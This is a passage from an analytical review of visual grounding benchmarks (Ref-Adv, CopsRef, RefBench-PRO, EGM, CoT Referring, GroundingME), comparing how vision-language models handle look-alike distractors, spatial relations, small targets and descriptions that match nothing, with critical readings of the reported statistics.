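Dong and colleagues selected photographs from the validation and test sets of COCO and OpenImages, a large image collection from Google. GPT-4o drafted about 4,000 of the 5,000 expressions in the following steps.

1. A program keeps photographs with at least three objects of one category, and puts a number on each of those objects.
2. GPT-4o picks the two most similar objects. It proposes two descriptors that separate this pair from the rest, and four that separate the two objects from each other. Two of those four should be easy to notice and two should be hard.
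3. One object of the pair becomes the target, and the other serves as the hard distractor. GPT-4o writes four expressions for the target. Each one combines a descriptor that rules out the rest of the group with a descriptor that rules out the hard distractor.
4. Three annotators try to find the target in the photograph without the numbers. They then see the correct box and judge whether the expression is correct and unambiguous, and whether the photograph really contains a hard distractor. The item stays only if all three approve it.

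The researchers had first asked GPT-4o to write each expression in a single step, but it added many redundant descriptors. Even with the two-stage method, annotators accepted only 18.7% of the machine-written expressions. This mattered little because drafting was cheap, at about $149 in total for the 4,000 accepted expressions. People wrote the benchmark's other expressions after confirming that the photograph contained a hard distractor.

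To rule out the hard distractor, an expression can state a property of the target ("the one sitting"), deny a property of the distractor ("the one not standing"), or do both. As a result, 21.25% of the expressions contain explicit negation, far more than in the RefCOCO family. Ref-Adv (2026) averages 4.01 distractors, almost the same as RefCOCO, but differs in that every photograph has at least two, one of which closely resembles the target. It also includes smaller targets, down to about 30 pixels across, compared with about 105 for the smallest in RefCOCO.

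The expressions were meant to be minimal, with every descriptor needed to identify the target. The procedure encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the expression is "the man in a coat who is sitting", where "sitting" is meant to rule out the hard distractor, another man in a coat, and "in a coat" is meant to rule out the rest of the group. If everyone else in the picture is standing, "sitting" is enough to identify him and "in a coat" is redundant. The annotators' check for a hard distractor would not catch this, because the standing man in a coat still counts as one.

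### Removing information from the expression

Dong and colleagues ran three checks on whether models need the whole expression. In the first, they replaced every expression with "the one", and in the second, they shuffled the words. In the third, a text-only language model listed the descriptors in each expression, deleted one at random and rewrote the sentence without it. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 2025 model with 72 billion parameters.

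| Test set | Original expression | "The one" | Random word order | One descriptor deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7% | 35.1% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9% | 39.4% | 78.2% | 83.6% |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 85.3% |
| Ref-Adv (2026) | 58.3% | 21.4% | 41.5% | 51.9% |

When the only text is "the one", the model finds the target in 21.4% of the new items and 35% to 39% of the older ones, so it gains less from guessing on the new items. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that Ref-Adv (2026) is less affected by bias, such as a tendency to choose the kind of object that is often the target. But the gap could also come from a difference in the number of candidates. A model that guessed the right category and then picked at random would be right half the time with one distractor, and at most a third of the time with two or more.

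Putting the words in random order lowers the score by 16.8 points on Ref-Adv (2026), compared with 9.9 on RefCOCO, 10.7 on RefCOCO+ and 14.6 on RefCOCOg. A model can only lose items it would otherwise have got right, so the loss as a share of the original score is also relevant. That share is 29% on Ref-Adv (2026) and 11% to 16% on the others. InternVL-3-14B, the other model in these checks, lost 13.6 points on RefCOCOg and 13.7 on Ref-Adv (2026), though the Ref-Adv (2026) loss was again a larger share of its original score.

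Shuffling the words on the RefCOCOg test set lowers Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by slightly more than the 12 points ViLBERT lost in 2020. A far larger language model might have been able to put the words back in order, but if Qwen2.5-VL-72B tries to do this, it often fails.

Deleting one descriptor from an expression is the most direct test of the shortcut argument, but its results are the least convincing. The score falls by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv (2026) and by 4.6 to 5.3 on the RefCOCO family, from which Dong and colleagues conclude that their benchmark has "far fewer" shortcuts. The difference is less than two points, although the loss is about twice as large as a share of the original score (11% compared with 5% or 6%). That supports "fewer", but the model still keeps 89% of its score when part of a supposedly minimal expression is missing.

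Some of the expressions probably include descriptors that aren't needed to identify the target. If every descriptor were necessary, each shortened expression would fit at least two objects, and a model with no other clue would be right at most half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 51.9% on the shortened expressions, even though it fails on four items in ten with the full ones. A good number of the shortened expressions must therefore still have identified the target, unless the model had some other way of guessing it.

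The small losses on RefCOCO are also odd. Its expressions average under four words, so they contain few unnecessary words. For example, deleting "on left" from "giraffe on left" leaves only "giraffe" for a photograph with at least two giraffes. Yet accuracy on RefCOCO fell only to 88.0%. Perhaps the rewriting often left short expressions nearly intact, or the model has memorized which objects RefCOCO's annotators described. Either would make RefCOCO a poor baseline for this check.

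The 58.3% starting score may also be the wrong baseline. The model got that score when prompted to reason before answering, but it scored 54.1% with a plain prompt. Dong and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used for the altered expressions. If they used the plain one, deleting a descriptor lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

### Scores on the public subset

Dong and colleagues have publicly released only 1,142 of the 5,000 expressions, as Ref-Adv-s, along with scoring code and each model's predicted boxes. The results below, from February 2026, give accuracy at 0.5, overall and by the number of distractors in the photograph.

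| Model | All items | 2–3 distractors | 4–6 distractors | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, plain prompt | 57.3% | 63.3% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted to reason | 59.3% | 63.5% | 54.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking version | 67.1% | 69.6% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.3% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.7% | 68.9% | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67.2% | 69.9% | 66.3% | 54.3% |
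| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

Prompting Qwen3-VL-235B to reason raises its Ref-Adv score by two points, while the version trained to reason scores almost ten points higher than the plain version. The smaller thinking versions had no such advantage on the RefCOCO family, so the benefit seems to depend on whether the task requires reasoning.

Larger models are more accurate only up to a point. Among the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rises from 44.4% with 2 billion parameters to 64.1% with 30 billion. But the four Qwen3.5 models, which range from 27 to 397 billion parameters, score within 1.3 points of each other. With 1,142 items, each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, so these differences are very little evidence that one model is better than another.

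Many of the boxes counted as correct are loose here too. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy falls from 68.0% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 55.6% at 0.75 and 34.2% at 0.9. Some of the failures at 0.5 could therefore be badly drawn boxes around the right object. Dong and colleagues report that models often choose the hard distractor, but they base this on looking at examples and give no count.

### Crowded photographs and the two versions of the benchmark

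With seven or more distractors, the Qwen3.5 models score 9 to 13 points below their overall accuracy on the subset, and Qwen3-VL-235B with a plain prompt scores 19 points below. More distractors mean more chances to pick the wrong object, but objects in crowded photographs also tend to be smaller, which makes them harder to box accurately. *FORUM* puts the group at only 129 items, so each score in the last column has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

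The effect almost disappears on the full set, where none of the 13 models loses more than 3.8 points with seven or more distractors. Most of those models were not run on the other set, so the clearest comparison comes from the three Qwen2.5-VL models that Dong and colleagues ran on both.

| Model | Full set, all items | Full set, 7 or more | Subset, all items | Subset, 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
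| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain prompt | 49.3% | 48.1% | 39.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, plain prompt | 52.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, plain prompt | 54.1% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted to reason | 58.3% | 55.6% | 52.4% | 38.8% |

With a plain prompt, the 72B model's overall accuracy is nearly the same on the full set and the subset, but seven or more distractors lower it by half a point on one and 13 points on the other. Prompting the model to reason raises its score on the full set but lowers it on the subset. Dong and colleagues describe the trends as consistent, but the trends match only in direction.

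The choice of items probably doesn't explain the difference. If the subset is part of the full set, the published scores imply that the 7B model scored about 52% on the other 3,858 items and the 72B model about 54%. A tenfold increase in size would then add 15 points on the released items but only 2 on the rest. Different prompts or settings seem a more likely explanation. Either way, scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and the subset is the better guide because other researchers can run it.

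Even on the subset, accuracy may not fall for every model as distractors increase. *FORUM* tests Qwen3.6-35B, released in April 2026, and reports the average of accuracy at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The model scores 50.9% with two or three distractors, 54.5% with four to six, and 54.3% with seven or more. This measure differs from that of Dong and colleagues, but it is stricter about small objects, so it should show a larger fall.

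Negation also has an unexpected effect. On the same average measure, Qwen3.6-35B scores 57.5% on negated expressions and 48.7% on the others. Negation occurs in 457 of the 1,142 public items (40%), about twice its share of the full set. One possible reason for the higher score is that a negated expression in this benchmark usually names a property of the hard distractor, which helps the model rule that object out. Some models still get negation wrong. In one example from *FORUM*, the target is a car that is not silver, and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, an open model from NVIDIA, puts its box on the silver car.

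### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

GPT-4o, when prompted to reason, had the highest score on the full set at 63.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closed models that wrote their own bounding boxes, scored 59.4% and 59.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45.2%. These results are from the February 2026 paper, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are not comparable with the rest because these two models chose among pre-marked objects. They didn't have to locate the target themselves, but they couldn't get it right if the segmentation program had missed it or outlined it badly. The outlines seem to have been a handicap at strict thresholds, as Claude's accuracy falls to 2.1% at a threshold of 0.9.

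GPT-4o may have had another advantage, since it wrote most of the expressions. It generated the descriptors from images with numbered objects, much like the input it received in the test. The annotators made sure that people could follow the expressions, but the expressions still rely on differences that GPT-4o had identified. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does worse on the roughly 1,000 expressions that people wrote.

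### People and newer models

Dong and colleagues report no human score in the paper, but their project page lists 90.3% for a "High" human expert and 80.6% for a "Medium" one, on a randomly selected part of the benchmark. They don't explain the labels or give the sample size. If we take these scores at face value, the best single model from February 2026 is 13 points behind the weaker expert and 22 behind the stronger one.

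An expert missed one item in ten even though three annotators had approved every item, probably because the annotators gave their verdict after seeing the correct box. Someone who had first picked the wrong object could look again, see the difference and approve the item. The benchmark can therefore include expressions that are correct but easy for a person to get wrong. Some items may also be faulty.

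Newer models' scores are close to those from February. The table gives accuracy at 0.5 and the month each source reported it.

| Model or method | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three-model vote | 69.8% | *FORUM*, September 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, retrained to work in steps | 67.7% | Gao and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.1% | *FORUM*, September 2026 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.7% | *FORUM*, September 2026 |
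| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 60.0% | *FORUM*, September 2026 |
| LocateAnything | 54.1% | Gao and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Grounding DINO | 19.7% | *FORUM*, September 2026 |

Small differences in this table are not reliable. Qwen3.5-27B has three published scores: 67.3% from Dong and colleagues, 66.7% from Gao and colleagues, and 64.3% from *FORUM*. A lead of two or three points can therefore come from how a laboratory runs the test. Grounding DINO's score is low, close to what Qwen2.5-VL-72B got on the full set when given no description.

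The retrained 2B model is the most surprising entry. Gao and colleagues taught it to break a complex expression into steps and to locate the intermediate objects before the target. It scores about as well as Qwen3.5 models with over a hundred times as many parameters, while Qwen3-VL-2B, its starting point, scored 42.5% in the same comparison. So a small model's failures on these items are at least partly a matter of training. (The new training data and Ref-Adv (2026) both draw on OpenImages, so familiar scenes may have helped.)

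The vote combines Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma-4-31B and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni. Each model proposes a box, and the method keeps the region that the most models chose and returns the box there that overlaps best with the others. *FORUM* argues that models from different developers rarely choose the same wrong look-alike. Errors are less correlated between model families than within them, averaging 0.47 and 0.63 respectively, but 0.47 is still considerable. In a second trio of models from different developers, a box that all three agreed on was wrong 15% of the time.

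In 72% of the cases where the vote failed, none of the three models had found the target. These cases make up about 22% of all items, so even a perfect method of choosing among the three boxes would reach only 78.2%, just below the weaker human expert's score. Some of these items may be faulty, but if the stronger expert's score is representative, at least half of them have an answer a careful person can find.

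It is unclear how the strongest closed models would do on Ref-Adv (2026). Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on their own benchmark, but their comparison on Ref-Adv covers only open models, as does the one in *FORUM*.

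## Accuracy as relations, look-alikes and small objects are added

Ref-Adv (2026) makes its items hard by choosing photographs with look-alikes, and its scores don't show how each added relation affects accuracy. To measure that effect, *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi, 2025) sorts 12,586 expressions by the number of spatial relations they contain. The expressions come from the test set of CopsRef, a dataset of real photographs with expressions averaging 14.4 words. Nine in ten contain at least one spatial relation, and the researchers identified 51 different relations in eight categories.

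### How a wrong anchor leads to a wrong target

An anchor is an object that an expression mentions only to help locate the target. Here is an invented expression in the style of CopsRef, with three relations and three anchors: "the cup that is on the tray that is to the left of the lamp that is behind the radio". The photograph shows a shelf that holds, from left to right, a tray, a lamp, a second tray and a second lamp. A radio stands in front of the first lamp, and each tray has a cup on it. A model can work backwards from the end of the expression:

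1. Find the radio. There is only one.
2. Find the lamp behind the radio, which is the first lamp.
3. Find the tray to the left of that lamp, which is the first tray.
4. Find the cup on that tray, which is the target.

If the model picks the second lamp at step 2, the nearest tray to the left of that lamp is the second one, so the model puts its box around the cup on that tray. It carried out steps 3 and 4 correctly, but its IoU with the target is 0, the same as if it had ignored everything after "cup". If each of the four steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the model would find the right cup 66% of the time.

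Models sometimes return an anchor, an object mentioned only to help locate the target, instead of the target itself. In one example from Tumu and colleagues, the target is a large branch to the right of a log, which is itself behind a large bear. Four of the five models they tested returned the log, and the fifth returned the bear. When two relations both apply directly to the target, models sometimes satisfy only one. Asked for a baseball player to the left of a black helmet and to the right of home plate, four models chose a player who was left of the helmet but not right of the plate. The researchers give these as examples and don't count how often each kind of error occurs.

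### From no relation to three

The table gives accuracy at 0.5. LLaVA is a general multimodal model with little training in grounding, and DeepSeek-VL2 is the "Tiny" version, the smallest in its family. MGA-Net is a small specialised model that splits an expression into parts and passes information along a graph of the objects. The baseline, OWL-ViT, is a detector that received only the name of the target's category.

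| Relations | Expressions | Grounding DINO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MGA-Net | LLaVA | DeepSeek-VL2 | OWL-ViT (category only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,202 | 73.9% | 66.1% | 62.4% | 42.9% | 41.1% | 67.8% |
| One | 3,787 | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.9% | 40.3% | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Two | 7,417 | 69.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 31.1% | 23.5% | 52.4% |
| Three | 180 | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 30.2% | 11.1% | 55.0% |

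DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA lose much of their accuracy as relations are added, but the two strongest models lose surprisingly little. Grounding DINO falls from 74% to 68% when three relations are added. It would have fallen to 54% if it had lost a tenth of its accuracy with each relation.

Only 180 expressions have three relations, so a score of about 65% on them has a margin of error of 7 points. That is too wide to show that Qwen2.5-VL is worse with three relations than with none. The drops in accuracy from one relation to two are more reliable. They are 6 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 5 for Grounding DINO, 9 for LLaVA and 19 for DeepSeek-VL2.

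The baseline, OWL-ViT, complicates even that comparison. It was not given the relations, yet its accuracy fell by 8 points from items with one relation to items with two, a larger drop than Grounding DINO's or Qwen2.5-VL's. The items with more relations must therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to following the text.

Tumu and colleagues suggest that look-alikes cause the fall in accuracy, because 41.4% of the photographs with two or three relations contain several instances of an object in the expression. Based on the study's totals, about 32% of the other photographs do. But OWL-ViT scores only 8.4 points lower on photographs with several instances, so a 10-point difference in their share would lower its accuracy by less than one point. Something else must account for most of the fall, possibly smaller or less recognisable targets, but the study doesn't break down its results by target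 size.

A larger problem with using CopsRef to measure reasoning is that most of its expressions don't require it. In 7,856 of the 12,586 items (62%), Grounding DINO found at most one instance of each object in the expression, so a model can identify the target from its category alone, without using the relations. Qwen2.5-VL still fails on 31.5% of these items, and these failures are 59% of its total. Most of its errors therefore occur on photographs with no look-alike to confuse with the target, unless Grounding DINO missed some objects.

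The annotations explain at least a few of these errors. For "the brown table that is to the left of the black cell phone", the correct box covers only the part of the table to the left of the phone. Grounding DINO, DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL each returned the whole table, and MGA-Net returned the part. Tumu and colleagues attribute this to MGA-Net's better comprehension of the relation, but it was the only model they trained for the task, so it may have learned how boxes are drawn in the dataset. That training may also explain its steady accuracy of 62% to 65%, which they attribute to its design.

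### Why one relation can help

Qwen2.5-VL gains 5 points of accuracy when one relation is added, while the category-only baseline loses 7. A relation can rule out look-alikes of the same colour, as "on the tray" does when there are two white cups. It also directs the model to an area of the photograph, which may help even when the relation isn't needed to identify the target.

However, the two groups contain different expressions about different photographs, so the gain doesn't show that adding a relation to the same description would raise accuracy. Grounding DINO gains nothing overall, and LLaVA loses almost 3 points.

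Accuracy also depends on the type of relation. The table covers expressions with one relation, and its last column gives the average across the five models that received the full text.

| Category | Example | Expressions | Grounding DINO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | "train that is at the colorful station" | 1,054 | 83.0% | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Absolute | "man on the right" | 56 | 82.1% | 80.7% | 65.0% |
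| Adjacency | "poster that is leaning against the wall" | 14 | 78.6% | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Proximity | "chair that is close to the white monitor" | 217 | 80.7% | 71.9% | 61.5% |
| Projective | "oven that is above the drawer" | 2,361 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| Unallocated | "next to", "enclosing" | 56 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| Directional | "car that is driving down the road" | 29 | 65.5% | 70.7% | 51.6% |

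(The eighth category, orientation, covers relations like "facing", which occur only in combination with others.)

Directional relations have the lowest average accuracy. Tumu and colleagues attribute this to the same word describing very different arrangements. For example, a napkin wrapped around a hot dog is partly hidden, while a box around a mirror is almost fully visible. This explanation is plausible, but with 29 expressions, each model's score has a margin of error of about 17 points.

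The result for projective relations, such as "left of", "above" and "behind", is based on far more data. Grounding DINO scores 14 points lower on them than on topological relations, and DeepSeek-VL2 scores 25 points lower, but Qwen2.5-VL scores only 2 points lower. Difficulty with left and right therefore seems to depend on the model.

Two relations can also form a chain or be joined by "and". In a chain, a wrong first anchor can lead the model to the wrong target, whereas relations joined by "and" each describe the target directly. If wrong anchors caused most errors, chains should be harder. DeepSeek-VL2 does score lower on chains (18.1%) than on "and" expressions (31.5%), but Grounding DINO scores slightly higher on chains (70.7% against 68.5%), and Qwen2.5-VL scores almost the same on both (65.8% and 65.7%).

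### Distractors, target size and intermediate objects

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RefBench-PRO*, compared visual and linguistic difficulty more directly. Their benchmark has 6,000 expressions in six groups of 1,000, over high-resolution photographs that each contain at least five objects. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the expressions, Grounding DINO supplied the boxes, and ten annotators corrected the results. For the 3,000 expressions about attributes, positions and order within a group, the researchers split the items into difficulty levels by three factors:

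- With more distractors, average performance fell by 20.77%.
- With smaller targets, as a share of the image area, it fell by 25.64%.
- With more "object hops", meaning intermediate objects mentioned to locate the target, it fell by 10.88%.

The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or proportions of the starting score. A model that starts at 60% would end at 39% if it lost 20.77 points, but at 48% if it lost 20.77% of its score. The paper's other figures indicate points. It reports an average drop of 6.02% from perception tasks to reasoning tasks, and the models in its results table drop by an average of just under 6 points, or about 12% of their perception score.

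The accuracy losses are larger for the visual factors than for the length of the chain, but they are hard to compare directly. Each loss depends on how far apart the easiest and hardest levels are, and there is no natural way to equate one more anchor with a given reduction in object size. The factors also overlap, since crowded photographs tend to contain smaller objects.

The scoring also inflates the effect of size, because *RefBench-PRO* averages accuracy over nine IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. A box that is 5 pixels too far to the right passes at all nine if the target is 200 pixels wide, but fails at four of them if the target is 30 pixels wide. Some of the 25.64-point loss therefore comes from imprecise boxes around the right object, and the published average doesn't separate these from boxes around the wrong object.

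The loss from distractors isn't purely visual either, because to tell two similar mugs apart, a model has to detect the difference and connect it to the word that names it. The results are good evidence that long chains are not the main difficulty in these photographs, but weaker evidence that visual perception is.

*CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,149 annotated questions about photographs of the kind a wearable camera takes. Across the models tested, grounding success correlated at 0.42 with target size, −0.25 with distance from the centre of the image, and only −0.12 with crowding. The crowding measure counts objects of every kind, though, so the weak correlation is little evidence about look-alikes. The paper also scores accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which again penalises small boxes.

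In the same study, Oh and colleagues reworded ambiguous questions, replacing vague references such as "this car" with specific ones such as "the grey car on the right". Accuracy on those questions improved by 44% on average, but Llama-3.2 and GPT-5-mini didn't benefit, so vague wording wasn't what limited their accuracy.

### Attributes that become attached to the wrong object

Models may make errors with look-alikes because they fail at binding, which means matching each property to the object that has it. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, but in different pairings. Similarly, a model that detects "striped" and "chipped" on a shelf of mugs, but not which mug has which property, can't tell the target from a hard distractor.

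Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that multimodal models use an index based on an object's position to keep its properties together, and traced binding errors to failures in this indexing. This would fit the difficulty with look-alikes, because a description such as "the blue striped mug" helps only if the model attaches both properties to the same place.

*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may also make a binding error after locating the target, by reporting a neighbour's attribute. An overlap score can't detect this error because the box is still correct. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) compares binding errors to the mistakes people make when they have to take in a scene too quickly. It studies Molmo, an open model that points to objects one at a time, on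 tasks such as counting and visual search. Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than referring expressions, so binding errors are a plausible but not established cause of wrong boxes.

### Asking other models why a small model failed

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) put more weight on language in their conclusion in *EGM*. They collected cases from the RefCOCO family in which InternVL-3-8B, an open model with 89.6% accuracy on those tests, had an IoU below 0.5. They then showed three proprietary models each photograph, with the correct box in green and the wrong one in red, and asked them to choose one of five reasons for the error.

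| Judge | Complex prompt | Ambiguous image | Wrong annotation | Small object | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.8% | 35.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 21.7% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8% | 17.9% | 27.6% | 0.2% | 7.5% |

On average, the judges attributed 52.8% of the failures to complex prompts. Zhan and colleagues note that small and large models in a family have visual encoders of nearly the same size and differ mainly in their language models. They conclude that small models perform worse because their text understanding is weaker.

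The "complex prompt" category is too broad to support this on its own. The judges' instructions defined it as complex wording in an image with several similar objects, and their examples of such wording included "left of" and "first". Many ordinary RefCOCO items meet both conditions. The judges also saw only failures. If they would have given the same label to half of InternVL's correct answers, it would not help explain the failures.

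The judges disagree most about annotation errors, to which GPT-4 attributes 0.6% of InternVL's failures and Gemini 3 Pro 27.6%. The hand-checked labels from Chen and colleagues provide a rough test. CogVLM-Grounding's accuracy before and after they removed faulty items implies that these items caused about 40% of its failures on RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ and about 22% on RefCOCOg. InternVL is a different model, but its overall accuracy is similar, so GPT-4's figure is hard to believe, while Gemini 3 Pro's is much closer to these estimates. GPT-4 must have put many faulty items in other categories, the largest of which was "complex prompt".

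Some judges do poorly at the task themselves, with GPT-5 scoring only 40.1% on the RefCOCO family, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. A low score doesn't necessarily make a model a poor judge, because checking a box already drawn on the picture is easier than writing coordinates. A more serious problem is that each failure could receive only one label, so when a small target was among look-alikes, a judge had to pick either the wording or the target's size as the cause. RefCOCO also has few small targets, which probably explains why the judges so rarely picked size.

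Larger models solve many of the cases labelled as complex, with InternVL-3-32B getting 29.9% right, InternVL-3-78B 42.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro 57.3%. But the researchers selected these cases because the 8B model had failed on them, so almost any other competent model would get some right. The 78B model's gains on these cases should add about 2.3 points to its overall accuracy, yet it scores only 1.8 points higher than the 8B model, so it must fail on some items that the smaller model gets right. A fairer test would compare how many failures of each type the larger model resolves, but Zhan and colleagues report this only for complex prompts.

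### Training a model to find the anchors first

If models fail because they lose track of a chain of relations, making them write it out should help. Dong, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) built training data for this purpose in *CoT Referring*. They rewrote expressions from the RefCOCO family and avoided datasets like CopsRef because those rely heavily on sentences generated from templates. For "the boy playing with a dog near the car", the model learns to locate the car, then the dog near it, and finally the boy.

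To prepare the data, Qwen3 listed the objects and put them in order, DeepSeek-V3 checked the order, Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew a box for each object, and GPT-4o checked the boxes. About 20,000 training examples remained after these checks. The same process produced a test set of 3,700 expressions, each with at least one anchor two or more steps from the target.

The resulting model, RefLM-8B, outputs a box and can pass it to a segmentation program to produce a mask. The order of the steps seems to matter, as the model's average mask IoU on the test set was 62.6% when trained with the ordered examples and 59.8% when trained without the reasoning order. On RefCOCOg, adding boxes for the anchors raised a similar overlap measure by 1.2 points, and putting them in order raised it by another 2.6.

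However, RefLM-8B's boxes are only about as accurate as those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had none of this training. Their average box IoUs on the test set are 67.3% and 67.0%. The test set may favor Qwen, since it includes only items for which the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew a good box around the target. Longer chains reduce accuracy only slightly. As the most distant anchor moves from two steps away to four or more, RefLM's box IoU falls from 68.1% to 66.8% and Qwen's from 68.1% to 65.6%.

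Zhan and colleagues also trained small models to reason briefly before answering, and their gains on the RefCOCO family were clearer. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 87.8% to 91.4%, slightly above the 90.7% of the 235B version. The trained 8B model scored 88.6% when prevented from writing its reasoning, so most of its gain depended on the written steps. The 2B model, though, rose from 83.6% to 88.7% without written reasoning and to 89.6% with it. Most of that gain came from the training itself, perhaps because the smaller model had more to learn about drawing boxes or about the dataset.

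Reasoning has uneven effects on harder expressions too. In the "relation" task of *RefBench-PRO*, each expression identifies an object by comparing it with another, such as one of the same colour. The thinking version of GLM-4.1V-9B scores 67.9% on this task, 11 points above the base version, while the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores only 1.5 points above the plain one. The largest gain from stepwise training is still the retrained Qwen3-VL-2B's 25 points on Ref-Adv (2026), perhaps because the answer is more likely to depend on locating the right anchor when a hard distractor is present.

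## GroundingME and descriptions that match nothing in the image

In the experiments described so far, every expression had a target, so a model could fail only by putting its box in the wrong place. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, added the case where nothing in the image fits. Their benchmark has 1,005 items, and in 201 of them the description contains a deliberate error, so the correct answer is to reject it. (When Akula and colleagues edited expressions, the new wording always had a new target.)

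### How the items were built

The other 804 items have a target, and fall into three categories.

| Category | Items | What separates the target from similar objects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine differences | 204 | Appearance, a component, written text, or a state such as moving or still | A boat with a certain number on its hull |
| Spatial relations | 300 | Its position relative to other objects, or a count | A flag with five more flags to its right |
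| Hidden or tiny | 300 | Various details, but the object is partly covered or very small | A person holding a camera, in an 8K photograph |
| Rejection | 201 | Nothing, because one of the details is false | A damaged maroon car "with its doors closed" |

The rejection items use the same four kinds of detail as the fine-difference items, with about 50 items for each kind. Li and colleagues built the benchmark in three stages:

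1. A tagging program lists the kinds of object in each photograph, Grounding DINO draws boxes around them, and a filter removes duplicate boxes. For the tiny objects, which come from a separate set of very high-resolution photographs, people drew the boxes by hand.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash describes the object inside a red frame. For tiny objects it sees only an enlarged crop, so it describes the object's appearance and not its surroundings.
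3. Annotators choose the items and rewrite the descriptions. They drop any category with fewer than three objects in the photograph, and mostly choose categories with more than five. Each description must fit exactly one object, except in the rejection items, where the annotators introduce an error so that it fits none.

The median description has 40 words, and the median target covers 1% of the photograph. Outside the high-resolution set, the median photograph has seven objects of the target's category.

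To check consistency, Li and colleagues had annotators independently judge 50 random items and measured each pair's agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on a share p of the items and would agree on a share e by chance, kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The pairs scored between 0.64 and 0.73, averaging 0.69. Li and colleagues don't specify what the annotators were judging. If they were sorting items into the four categories, a kappa of 0.69 would mean they agreed on about 77% of them, which is decent but leaves some items in dispute.

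A second check is more useful for the rejection items. People decided whether to reject the description in each of 100 items, 51 of them rejection items, and were right on 91. The paper reports a precision of 88.24% and a recall of 93.75%, but those labels must be swapped, because recall is a fraction of the 51 rejection items and only 88.24% gives a whole number of them. People therefore rejected 45 of the 51 false descriptions and wrongly rejected 3 of the 49 true ones. Some of the errors in the false descriptions are evidently easy to miss, but most are not.

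### Twenty-five models without thinking

Li and colleagues tested 25 models with thinking mode off. They instructed each model to output at most one box, and to output "null" if no object matched every detail of the description. The table gives accuracy at 0.5 for eight of the models, except on the rejection items, where it gives the share of descriptions that each model rejected.

| Model | Fine differences | Spatial relations | Hidden or tiny | Rejection | All items |
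|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.6% | 49.7% | 54.0% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 59.8% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.0% | 47.3% | 34.0% | 0% | 39.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 52.9% | 42.0% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.5% | 40.3% | 23.7% | 3.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8% | 34.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 18.1% | 22.3% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
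| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Sixteen of the 25 models never rejected a description, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection score, 7.0%. A model that always draws a box can score at most 80% overall, so the totals understate how well the leading models find objects that exist. On the 804 items with a target, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 56%, close to its 57% on the public part of Ref-Adv (2026) with a plain prompt.

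Most of the models score lower on counting than on other spatial relations. Qwen3-VL-235B scores 62.7% when the description places the target relative to other objects and 36.7% when it depends on a number or an order. Among descriptions that rely on fine differences, it scores highest on those about written text (84.0%) and lowest on those about an object's state (50.0%).

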